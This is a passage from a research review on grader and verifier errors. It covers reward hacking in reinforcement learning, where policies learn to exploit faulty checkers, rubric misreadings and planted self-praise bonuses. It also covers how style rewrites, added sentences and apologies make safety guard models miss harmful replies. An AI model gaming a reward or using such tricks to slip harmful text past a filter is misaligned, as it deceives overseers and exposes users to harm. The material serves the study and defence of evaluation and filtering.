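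In one test, the rewards for a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, were deliberately corrupted. The checker passed 20% of wrong answers and failed 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training and 17.6% after training on the corrupted rewards. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. The errors were not fully random, so the corrections can tolerate some departure from their assumptions.

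A second test used the natural errors of a rule-based program, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. To estimate q1 during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language-model grader. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks. With "Appeals", answers rejected by the program could still earn a reward if TinyV accepted them.

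| Policy | Untrained | Rule-based program | Language-model grader | Program with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the program alone. Rewards from a language-model grader produced worse policies than the program's rewards did in all four cases, and left Llama less accurate than before training. Appeals without the correction also lowered accuracy for three of the four models. Restoring rewards to correct answers should have helped, so TinyV may also have accepted wrong answers. The experiment does not establish this.

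Neither correction solves the problem of the empty phrase. In the earlier example, the backward correction changes the trick's average reward to (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.71 and the honest policy's to 0.30. The trick still earns more because the correction uses the grader's average error rates, and the grader's error rate on the phrase is much higher. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on an answer's content. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

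### Does training tolerate grading errors?

Some researchers have concluded that an imperfect grader is good enough for training, while others have found that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error.

The studies in which training tolerated grading errors mostly used random errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. When the researchers reversed half of the rewards, the policy learned nothing, as the formula predicts for J = 0.

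Errors that resemble the policy's own mistakes do more damage. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Even the 9.8-point drop may understate the harm, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. The forward correction failed on these errors even when it used the true error rates.

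The distinction between random and systematic errors explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also lowers final accuracy if training stops after a fixed number of steps. In one study with a fixed training length and a penalty for drifting from the original model, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. False positives also seem to do more harm than false negatives. With J fixed at 0.3 on programming tasks, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

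The evidence that training tolerates grading errors also depends heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the questions. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. If a model improves when its rewards contain no information, its improvement under a noisy grader is weak evidence of how much noise training can tolerate.

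### Errors that many questions share

A grading error's effect may also depend on how many questions it applies to. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* by training a very small network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors fixed.

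Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. Training reduced this share to 2.5% and brought accuracy to 97.4% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share after training was 16% and accuracy was 84.0%, but the ten runs varied too much to establish that the share had increased. With GRPO, however, the share rose by 66 percentage points.

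The number of problems sharing a grading error matters because all the problems train the same network. Each problem on which the checker wrongly accepts "47" makes that answer more likely on every problem, and each problem on which it rejects "47" makes it less likely. Training on the other problems therefore counteracts an error that affects only a few. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

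This affects which errors a developer should fix first. In a further test, the researchers repaired either the one error shared by all the problems or the same number of separate errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after the shared repair and 90.9% after the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 7.8 to 38 points. Most of the 7.8-point gap also appeared in a control whose problems shared no parameters, so only the 38-point gap is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

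Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because their errors differed in this way, but they haven't tested this on real language models. The idea fits what is known about empty replies. Faulty software tests often accept a different wrong program for each task, whereas a grader that accepts "Solution" may accept it on most of the questions it grades.

### Why the reward curve cannot reveal the problem

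The reward rises during training whether the policy is getting better at the task or at exploiting the grader. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this case for a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the grader accepts a share A of the answers, and a share h of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is A × (1 − h). Suppose A rises from 50% to 80% during training while h rises from 20% to 60%. The reward rises by 30 percentage points, but the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 32%.

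Moya and colleagues identify two forces that affect h. The first reinforces itself, because accepted errors contribute more to each update as they become more common. The second depends on what accepted errors have in common with correct answers. For example, if correct answers are neater than rejected ones and accepted errors are neater still, learning from the correct answers also promotes the errors. If accepted errors are instead less neat than correct answers, this force can reduce h.

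They also prove that the questions, answers and rewards recorded during training are not enough to detect the errors. If every accepted answer were correct on one task and some were wrong on another, but the grader returned the same verdicts on both, the training runs would be identical. Any alarm computed from the record alone would therefore go off equally often in both cases. The proof does not rule out detection by someone who can judge the answers independently. A person who opened the log and saw thousands of replies of "Thought Process:" would know at once that something was wrong.

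A developer can supply this missing information by auditing some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% would be rejected by the checker. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

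The researchers then changed the updates to make the errors found by audits less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. Because the checker accepts only correct answers and exploits, fewer exploits meant more correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The case was unusually favourable because the task had one simple exploit and the audits were never wrong. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, using a trusted checker at every tenth step did not prevent the worst collapses. Preventing them required one at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

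### Rubric rewards and a stronger grader

A rubric adds another source of error, because an answer may meet every criterion and still be bad. The grader may also credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They compared their two graders with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the training. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria. The stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

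Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These percentages describe only newly credited criteria, so they don't mean that most of the reward was undeserved.

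The medical policy trained with the weaker grader got worse late in training while its training reward kept rising, so the reward did not show when the policy stopped improving. The policy's score on HealthBench, which neither grader had influenced, peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

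Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of misreading. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, as when an answer gives a warning but not the required dose. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. During training, the policy apparently produced more and more answers that were prone to these same misreadings, rather than answers that misled the grader in a new way.

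### When the rubric leaves something out

Using a stronger grader did not solve the second problem. The panel compared answers from the untrained medical model with answers from the one trained under the stronger grader. The panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

On a 1-to-7 scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality. The rubrics help explain this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required claims to be true or something undesirable to be absent. A model can meet many of the criteria for including something by writing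 more, and the answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

This is good evidence that the rubrics were incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. The researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and train again, and they ran each configuration only once. The verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, but a general preference for long answers can't explain them, because the models preferred the shorter answers. The result also fits *ImpossibleRubrics*, in which changing the grader rarely changed the outcome for an adversarial answer.

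A stronger grader is also an imperfect check on training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against graders that reason at length learned to write answers that also fooled the separate grader meant to measure true quality. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The three models in the panel could share this kind of weakness, although they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

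### Planting a known bias

Researchers can more easily tell when a policy starts exploiting a grader if they know the grader's fault in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such faults deliberately. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against a rubric. A second copy checked for a particular habit, such as praising one's own answer, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever the habit appeared. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the combined reward and tracked the rubric score separately.

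They tested four habits on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while the rubric score fell or stopped rising. The table shows the step at which the two scores diverged and the habit was common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio compares how often the habit appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means it was more common in bad ones. The last two columns give test scores after training. The VerInstruct runs were tested on IFBench, which measures instruction following, and the others on HealthBench.

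| Tasks | Rewarded habit | Step | Odds ratio | Score with the bonus | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
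| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

Habits that often appeared in good answers became common early, probably because training was already making those answers more likely. Self-praise took far longer to become common on both sets of tasks, but did the most damage. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, and four of the six policies scored lower than that after training. A short test run can miss a fault, since a developer who stopped at step 400 would have concluded that the bonus for self-praise was harmless. Six runs with one small policy are too few to establish a general rule about timing.

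The rubrics did not mention any of the habits, so the fault here lay in the grader by design. The rubric score only approximates quality, because the model that produced it has its own biases.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It was given the questions, answers, rubrics and combined rewards, but not the separate bonus. The better of two versions found the exploit in all six runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, because the agent can compare early answers with late ones and has learned in its own training that self-praise does not make medical advice better. The comparison included only runs with an exploit, so it does not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

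### Learned reward models

A separate reward model can make the same kinds of error as a grader. Gupta and Joshi describe one that scores the individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing the answers of a policy trained against it removed 43% of the policy's gain in reward, so much of that gain had come from wording. In another study, a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 71% to 31% when its reward came from a model of this type.

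Reward models can also give high scores to nonsensical text, because they learn from a limited set of examples that may include nothing like it. A low false-positive rate on ordinary answers does not rule this out, and a model with a low rate may still reject many correct answers. One mathematics reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of the wrong answers in a test set but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

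*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a reward model to separate content from style. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine an answer's score, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other training pairs differ mainly in features that should not matter, and the reward model learns to score both answers equally. The first kind of pair serves the same purpose as a meaning-changing edit in a test of a grader, and the second the same purpose as a meaning-preserving edit.

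The method raised average accuracy by up to about 5% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. However, higher accuracy on such a benchmark does not guarantee better training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based grader that was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but produced better policies.

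## How grading errors enter safety filters and safety scores

Safety graders look for harm, so a "positive" here is a harmful reply. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful reply that the grader labels safe. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless reply that the grader labels harmful.

Developers use safety graders to filter replies and to evaluate models. In a deployed system, a guard model (a classifier, often itself a language model, that labels text as safe or harmful) checks replies before users see them, and the system blocks those it flags. In a safety evaluation, a grader labels a model's replies to a set of test requests, and the developer reports the share flagged as harmful. Every harmful reply that a filter misses reaches a user. In an evaluation, misses lower the reported share and false alarms raise it, so the two partly cancel. False alarms tend to outnumber misses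 when harmful replies are rare.

### Counting harmful replies when they are rare

Suppose a grader flags 90% of harmful replies and clears 95% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's replies are harmful, the identity for pass rates gives a flagged share of 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925, or 9.25%. This is nearly double the true share of harmful replies, and more than half of the flagged replies are harmless.

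| Truly harmful | Caught | False alarms | Reported as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 1% | 0.90% | 4.95% | 5.85% |
| 5% | 4.50% | 4.75% | 9.25% |
| 20% | 18.00% | 4.00% | 22.00% |

A model that never gave a harmful reply would still score 5%. A model with 5% harmful replies gives five times as many as a model with 1%, but its reported score is only 1.6 times as high.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examined whether an agent's stored memories led it to give unsafe replies it would not otherwise have given. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies, one written with the memories and one without, and found 81 such cases. The grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, flagged all 81 but also 80 other pairs, which raised the measured rate from 9.5% to 18.8%.

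In principle, developers can correct a safety score as they can a benchmark score, but the error rates have to come from replies similar to those being scored. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with harmful requests, first stated plainly and then disguised by known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Its group of graders flagged 11.08% of replies to the plain requests and 18.65% of those to the disguised ones. On a separate calibration set, the same graders missed 16.4% of harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones.

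These figures are inconsistent. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, so correcting either reported score for false alarms gives a negative share of harmful replies. The graders must have raised false alarms far less often on the benchmark than on the calibration set. One likely reason is that the calibration set contained only replies to disguised requests, which are harder to judge than plain refusals. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the reported rates as precise. They instead grade each model relative to a reference model, which removes some of the error common to the models but not errors that vary with a reply's length or format.

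A grader can also distort a comparison when it is equally accurate on both systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which half of each system's replies are harmful and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. If the grader flags 76% of the first system's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, the evaluation reports that 46% of that system's replies are harmful. If the rates for the second system are 90% and 30%, the evaluation reports 60%.

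### When most of the flagged replies are harmless

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 replies that one grader had flagged as harmful in tests of four models, and found that only 1,437 of them, about 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages the wrong way round, but its other data support this reading.) The labelling rules counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the information to work, so they were not especially narrow.

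The researchers then tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, hence the paper's title. But every harmless reply in the subset was one that another grader had already flagged by mistake. Most replies in a safety evaluation are easier to grade, because models often refuse. The result is therefore strong evidence about how far to trust a flag in this kind of test, but much weaker evidence about a grader's accuracy on all replies.

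### Rewritten replies

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how safety graders respond when only a reply's style changes. They used 100 replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. A language model rewrote each reply as a list, a formal news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports.

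The table shows how four graders handled the originals and the stories.

| Grader | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, story | Harmless replies flagged, original | Harmless replies flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

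The story style raised the miss rate by 0.24 for HarmBench's classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but that is its new miss rate.) All three graders also flagged fewer harmless replies, so the style made them more lenient in general. It also made them less accurate overall, because they lost more correct verdicts on harmful replies than they gained on harmless ones. There were only 50 harmful replies, so WildGuard's increase comes from five replies.

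Rewriting answers as news reports doubled the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier but hardly affected the other graders, and rewriting them as lists made little difference to any grader. The rewriting was not meant to deceive the graders, so similar errors could occur whenever a model happens to answer in narrative form.

If a filter misses 10% of harmful replies, 100 out of every 1,000 get through. If the miss rate rises by 0.24, to 34%, 340 get through, assuming all the harmful replies are in the style that raises the miss rate. If only a tenth of them are, the total is 124, and a developer who looked only at the overall miss rate might not notice the problem.

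Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested guard models with smaller changes of wording. These models give each reply a safety score from 0 to 1 and label it safe if the score is above 0.5. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Both replies are refusals, so labeling the second one unsafe is clearly a false alarm.

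The researchers used a small language model to paraphrase replies and tested six guards on the paraphrases. At least one paraphrase reversed the label for fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently labelled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labelled unsafe, depending on the guard.

The higher figures probably overstate the guards' errors. The model that wrote the paraphrases also judged which of them preserved the meaning, and when Pinneri and Louizos tested it on sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. When they kept only its most confident decisions, it was right about 92% of the time but found just 6.5% of the true matches. In one of the paper's examples, changing "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised a guard's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence makes a different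 and milder demand, which is some reason for a higher score. The rate also grows with the number of paraphrases, because a reply is counted if any one of its paraphrases reverses the label.

### One added sentence

An experiment can avoid paraphrases that might change a reply's meaning by leaving the reply intact and adding text around it. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. They compared eight graders' verdicts before and after adding nine fixed passages, most of them a sentence or two long. Some passages changed only the tone, while others also added a new claim. The harmful replies remained harmful because all their original text was still there.

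The added passages changed few of most graders' verdicts, but two graders were vulnerable. One passage reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, and another reversed 12.3% of those by Llama Guard 4, a deployed guard model. The passage that worked best on GPT-4o-mini also reversed 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A second deployed guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was unaffected. No passage reversed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% of replies on which its verdicts varied when it graded the same text three times.

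Random variation does not explain the large effects. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5% of the original replies, and taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the 19.9% figure only to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 made the same mistake all three times on 11.9% of the replies.

Even if a sentence with a new claim changes what the reply says, a reader could still use the harmful content, so the change does not excuse the reversed verdicts. Passages that changed only the tone had much smaller effects, reversing on average 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. People checked 100 of the reversals and confirmed that all 44 replies newly labelled safe were harmful. They disagreed with ten cases in the other direction, where the benchmark had mislabelled harmful replies as refusals. One of the paper's authors did most of this checking, and the independent annotator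 saw 40 items.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied graders that choose the safer of two replies. In one test, the graders compared a reply with the same reply with an apology in front, so the right verdict was a tie. Nine of the eleven graders preferred the version with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One strongly preferred the original, and one was nearly neutral.

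The effect was smaller in a more realistic comparison between replies from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29 points, and padding changed it by no more than two. The apology probably had a larger effect in the first test because it was the only difference between the replies, so even a slight preference could decide the verdict. But 15 points is enough to make a model that apologises before giving harmful advice look safer than one that gives the same advice without apologising.

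All eleven graders were released in 2024 or earlier, and they agreed with human annotators only 62% to 71% of the time. In most model families, larger models agreed with the annotators more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently less sensitive to these changes.

### Remedies

Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guards, without human labels, to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same reply. Using the average score of each group of paraphrases as the target made the guards more consistent, but it pushed all their scores towards "safe" and lowered their accuracy. The researchers therefore chose the target according to how the scores were spread. For example, they set it near the lower scores if a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest.

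This method cut the average rate of reversed labels by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on a separate test set with human labels rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five of the six guards and fell slightly for the sixth. A consistent guard could still be inaccurate. The small version of ShieldGemma ended with the lowest reversal rate of the six, 6.5%, but was right on only 49% of the test set.

The gains carried over only partly to styles not used in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Confident "unsafe" labels became more stable for all six guards, but confident "safe" labels became less stable for three of them, including the larger Granite Guardian, whose reversal rate for these labels rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. A filter would block harmless replies when their labels changed from "safe" to "unsafe".

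Changing the grader's instructions takes less work than training it. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a short prompt with instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look only for specific, usable harmful content. The largest reversal rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already included an instruction to judge content and not tone, so that instruction alone was not enough. The new prompt was also shorter and worded differently, and the experiment does not show which change helped. The new prompt did slightly worse in one case, where a passage reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts on refusals, up from 0.4% under the original prompt.

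Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant propose even narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, but did not test them. They tested panels of graders that decide by majority vote. The best panel had three members, chosen partly because two of them had opposite preferences about the order of the replies. It was less sensitive than most individual graders, but apologies and order still affected it. They chose its members using results from the same data, so a panel chosen in advance might do worse.

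A panel of graders can't correct errors that its members share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were nearly unanimous on some types of request but disagreed with people. When the other graders were all wrong about a reply, the remaining grader was much less accurate than usual.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend that developers add fixed passages to the replies in an evaluation, grade the replies again, and report the *flip rate*, the share of initially correct verdicts that change, beside the safety score. The test is cheap, since their whole experiment cost less than $10 in model fees, but someone has to know which of the initial verdicts were correct.

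A flip rate is most useful when reported with the rate at which the grader contradicts itself on identical text, and when flips from harmful to safe, which let harmful replies through a filter, are counted separately from flips from safe to harmful, which block harmless ones. The flip rate cannot be subtracted from the safety score, because it does not measure how often real replies contain the passages that cause flips. It also can't replace the error rates, because a grader can be consistent and still be wrong.

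### The cost of over-caution

The simplest way to reduce misses is to flag more replies. Suppose a filter checks 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful replies and clears 95% of the harmless ones, it misses 100 harmful replies and blocks 4,950 harmless ones. A stricter setting that catches 95% of the harmful replies and clears 90% of the harmless ones would miss 50 and block 9,900, or 99 more harmless replies blocked for each additional harmful one caught.

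That may be a good trade if the harmful replies explain how to make a weapon, but a poor one if they contain mild insults. The filter may also block replies that someone needs, such as advice on a safe dose of medicine or on helping a friend who is thinking about suicide. A developer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate for each type of harm before deciding how strict to make the filter.

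Maple and colleagues tuned their graders to miss few harmful replies, and accepted more false alarms in return. This makes sense for a filter against serious harm. In an evaluation, however, false alarms can make a model that discusses sensitive subjects responsibly look worse than one that refuses to discuss them. Maple and colleagues note that developers can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks by training it to reject anything that resembles one, even when the request is harmless. They recommend reading safety scores together with measures of capability, because a model that did nothing would be perfectly safe.

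## What a meaning-sensitive grading test should measure

A grader can reject empty answers but miss a reversed fact, or catch reversed facts but mark down a correct paraphrase. A developer choosing a grader therefore needs to test for several faults together, and there appears to be no published standard for doing so. The test proposed here combines elements of published experiments, but nobody seems to have tried them all together.

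The basic unit of the test is a *matched set* of four answers to one question: a correct answer, a paraphrase of it, a wrong answer that uses nearly the same words as the correct one, and an answer with no content. The table shows a set whose reference answer is "Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun", and how two useless graders would grade it. One passes every answer, and the other passes any answer that shares most of its words with the reference.

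| Answer | Correct verdict | Grader that passes everything | Grader that matches words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun." | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "No planet orbits nearer to the Sun than Mercury." | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Venus is the planet closest to the Sun." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Both graders get two of the four verdicts right, so each would score 50% if the developer scored each verdict separately. If a grader must get all four verdicts right to pass a set, both score zero. A grader that guessed each verdict at random would pass one set in 16 on average.

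If the grader is supposed to match answers to a reference, the test set should also include a swapped reference. When the swapped reference names Venus, the grader should pass the Venus answer and fail the Mercury answer.

### Counting sets and counting errors

All-or-nothing scoring comes from tests of other language tasks, where researchers call such groups of near-identical items contrast sets. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) shows that models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how many groups they get fully right. If 200 items form 100 pairs, a model that answers 130 items correctly may have anywhere from 30 to 65 pairs fully right. The paper suggests comparing the observed number of complete pairs with the numbers that result from distributing the same number of correct answers at random. By this measure, a model with 65% accuracy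 and 45 complete pairs does at least as well as 93% of random arrangements. A model with 75% accuracy and 55 complete pairs does at least as well as only 37%, even though it has higher accuracy and more complete pairs.

Their comparison assumes that all items are equally difficult, which is unlikely in a matched set because the empty answer should usually be the easiest to grade. For graders it is more informative to report each kind of error separately, next to the share of sets passed:

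- correct answers failed
- paraphrases failed
- near-identical wrong answers passed
- empty answers passed
- wrong verdicts under a swapped reference

The share of sets a grader passes does not show whether it is too lenient or too strict. Suppose a grader gets 95% of the verdicts right on 100 sets of four, which means 20 errors, and each error is in a different set. If all 20 are near-identical wrong answers that it accepted, it passes 80 sets and misses one such answer in five. If all 20 are paraphrases that it rejected, it also passes 80 sets.

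A hundred sets is also a small sample. If a grader fails 5, the 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from roughly 2% to 11%. With 25 failures in 500 sets, the interval narrows to roughly 3% to 7%. Even a grader with no failures in 100 sets could have a true failure rate of almost 4%. These intervals assume that the sets are independent, so ten sets built from one question should not count as ten independent sets.

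The developer should record what kind of edit made each wrong answer wrong, because graders catch some kinds much more often than others. In Chen and colleagues' study of overclaiming, the graders detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". The same graders would have looked about twice as sensitive on a test made only of strengthened quantifiers as on one made only of removed hedges.

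Graders that return a score need a pass mark before they can pass or fail a set, and a pass mark chosen to suit a grader can make it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues asked each grader for a score, chose the pass marks themselves, and compared graders only at pass marks where at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. At those pass marks, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 56% of the meaning-changing edits and Llama 4 Scout caught 9%.

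Developers should not use error rates from matched sets to correct a benchmark score. Matched sets contain far more near-misses and empty answers than ordinary output, so a grader's true-negative rate will usually be lower on these sets than on ordinary output. Correcting a score requires a labelled random sample of ordinary output.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Two existing tools automate parts of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes free software from RAND, an American research organisation, that generates tests for a given grader from a set of answers. Besides the layout and paraphrase tests already discussed, the software includes a length test and a label-flip test. In the length test, a longer or shorter version of an answer should get the same verdict. In the label-flip test, a version changed to break the rubric should get the opposite verdict. The software also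 submits exact copies of answers to measure random variation, and for graders that use a scale, it writes answers meant to earn each score.

GPT-4o mini wrote the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. A person could then accept, edit or reject each item. Reviewers accepted every item unchanged for the student essays and the two sets of safety questions, HarmBench and FORTRESS. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the harness edits the record of what an agent did. Reviewers changed 14 of the 16 records meant to break the rubric but only 2 of the 16 meant to satisfy it. RAND attributes the difference mainly to safety training in GPT-4o, which made these edits.

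The table shows how often each grader gave the expected verdict, averaged over the tests for each benchmark.

| Grader | Essays (%) | HarmBench (%) | FORTRESS (%) | AgentHarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 81.3 |

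No grader was reliable on every benchmark, and the cheapest, Llama 4 Maverick, did as well as or better than the others on most benchmarks. But graders with the same overall score can differ in important ways. Gemini and Claude Opus both scored 81.3% on AgentHarm, yet Opus missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 acceptable records, while Gemini missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4.

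A grader can also get a high average without ever changing its verdict. Only one of the eight FORTRESS tests, the label flip, requires a different verdict after the edit. A grader that judged every original correctly and kept the same verdict after every edit would score 87.5%, more than any of the four real graders. On the label flip, those four averaged 50.0% on FORTRESS and 63.3% on HarmBench. About ten items per test is too few to rank the graders, but these scores are low enough to show why a developer should look at the label flip separately.

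### SANE

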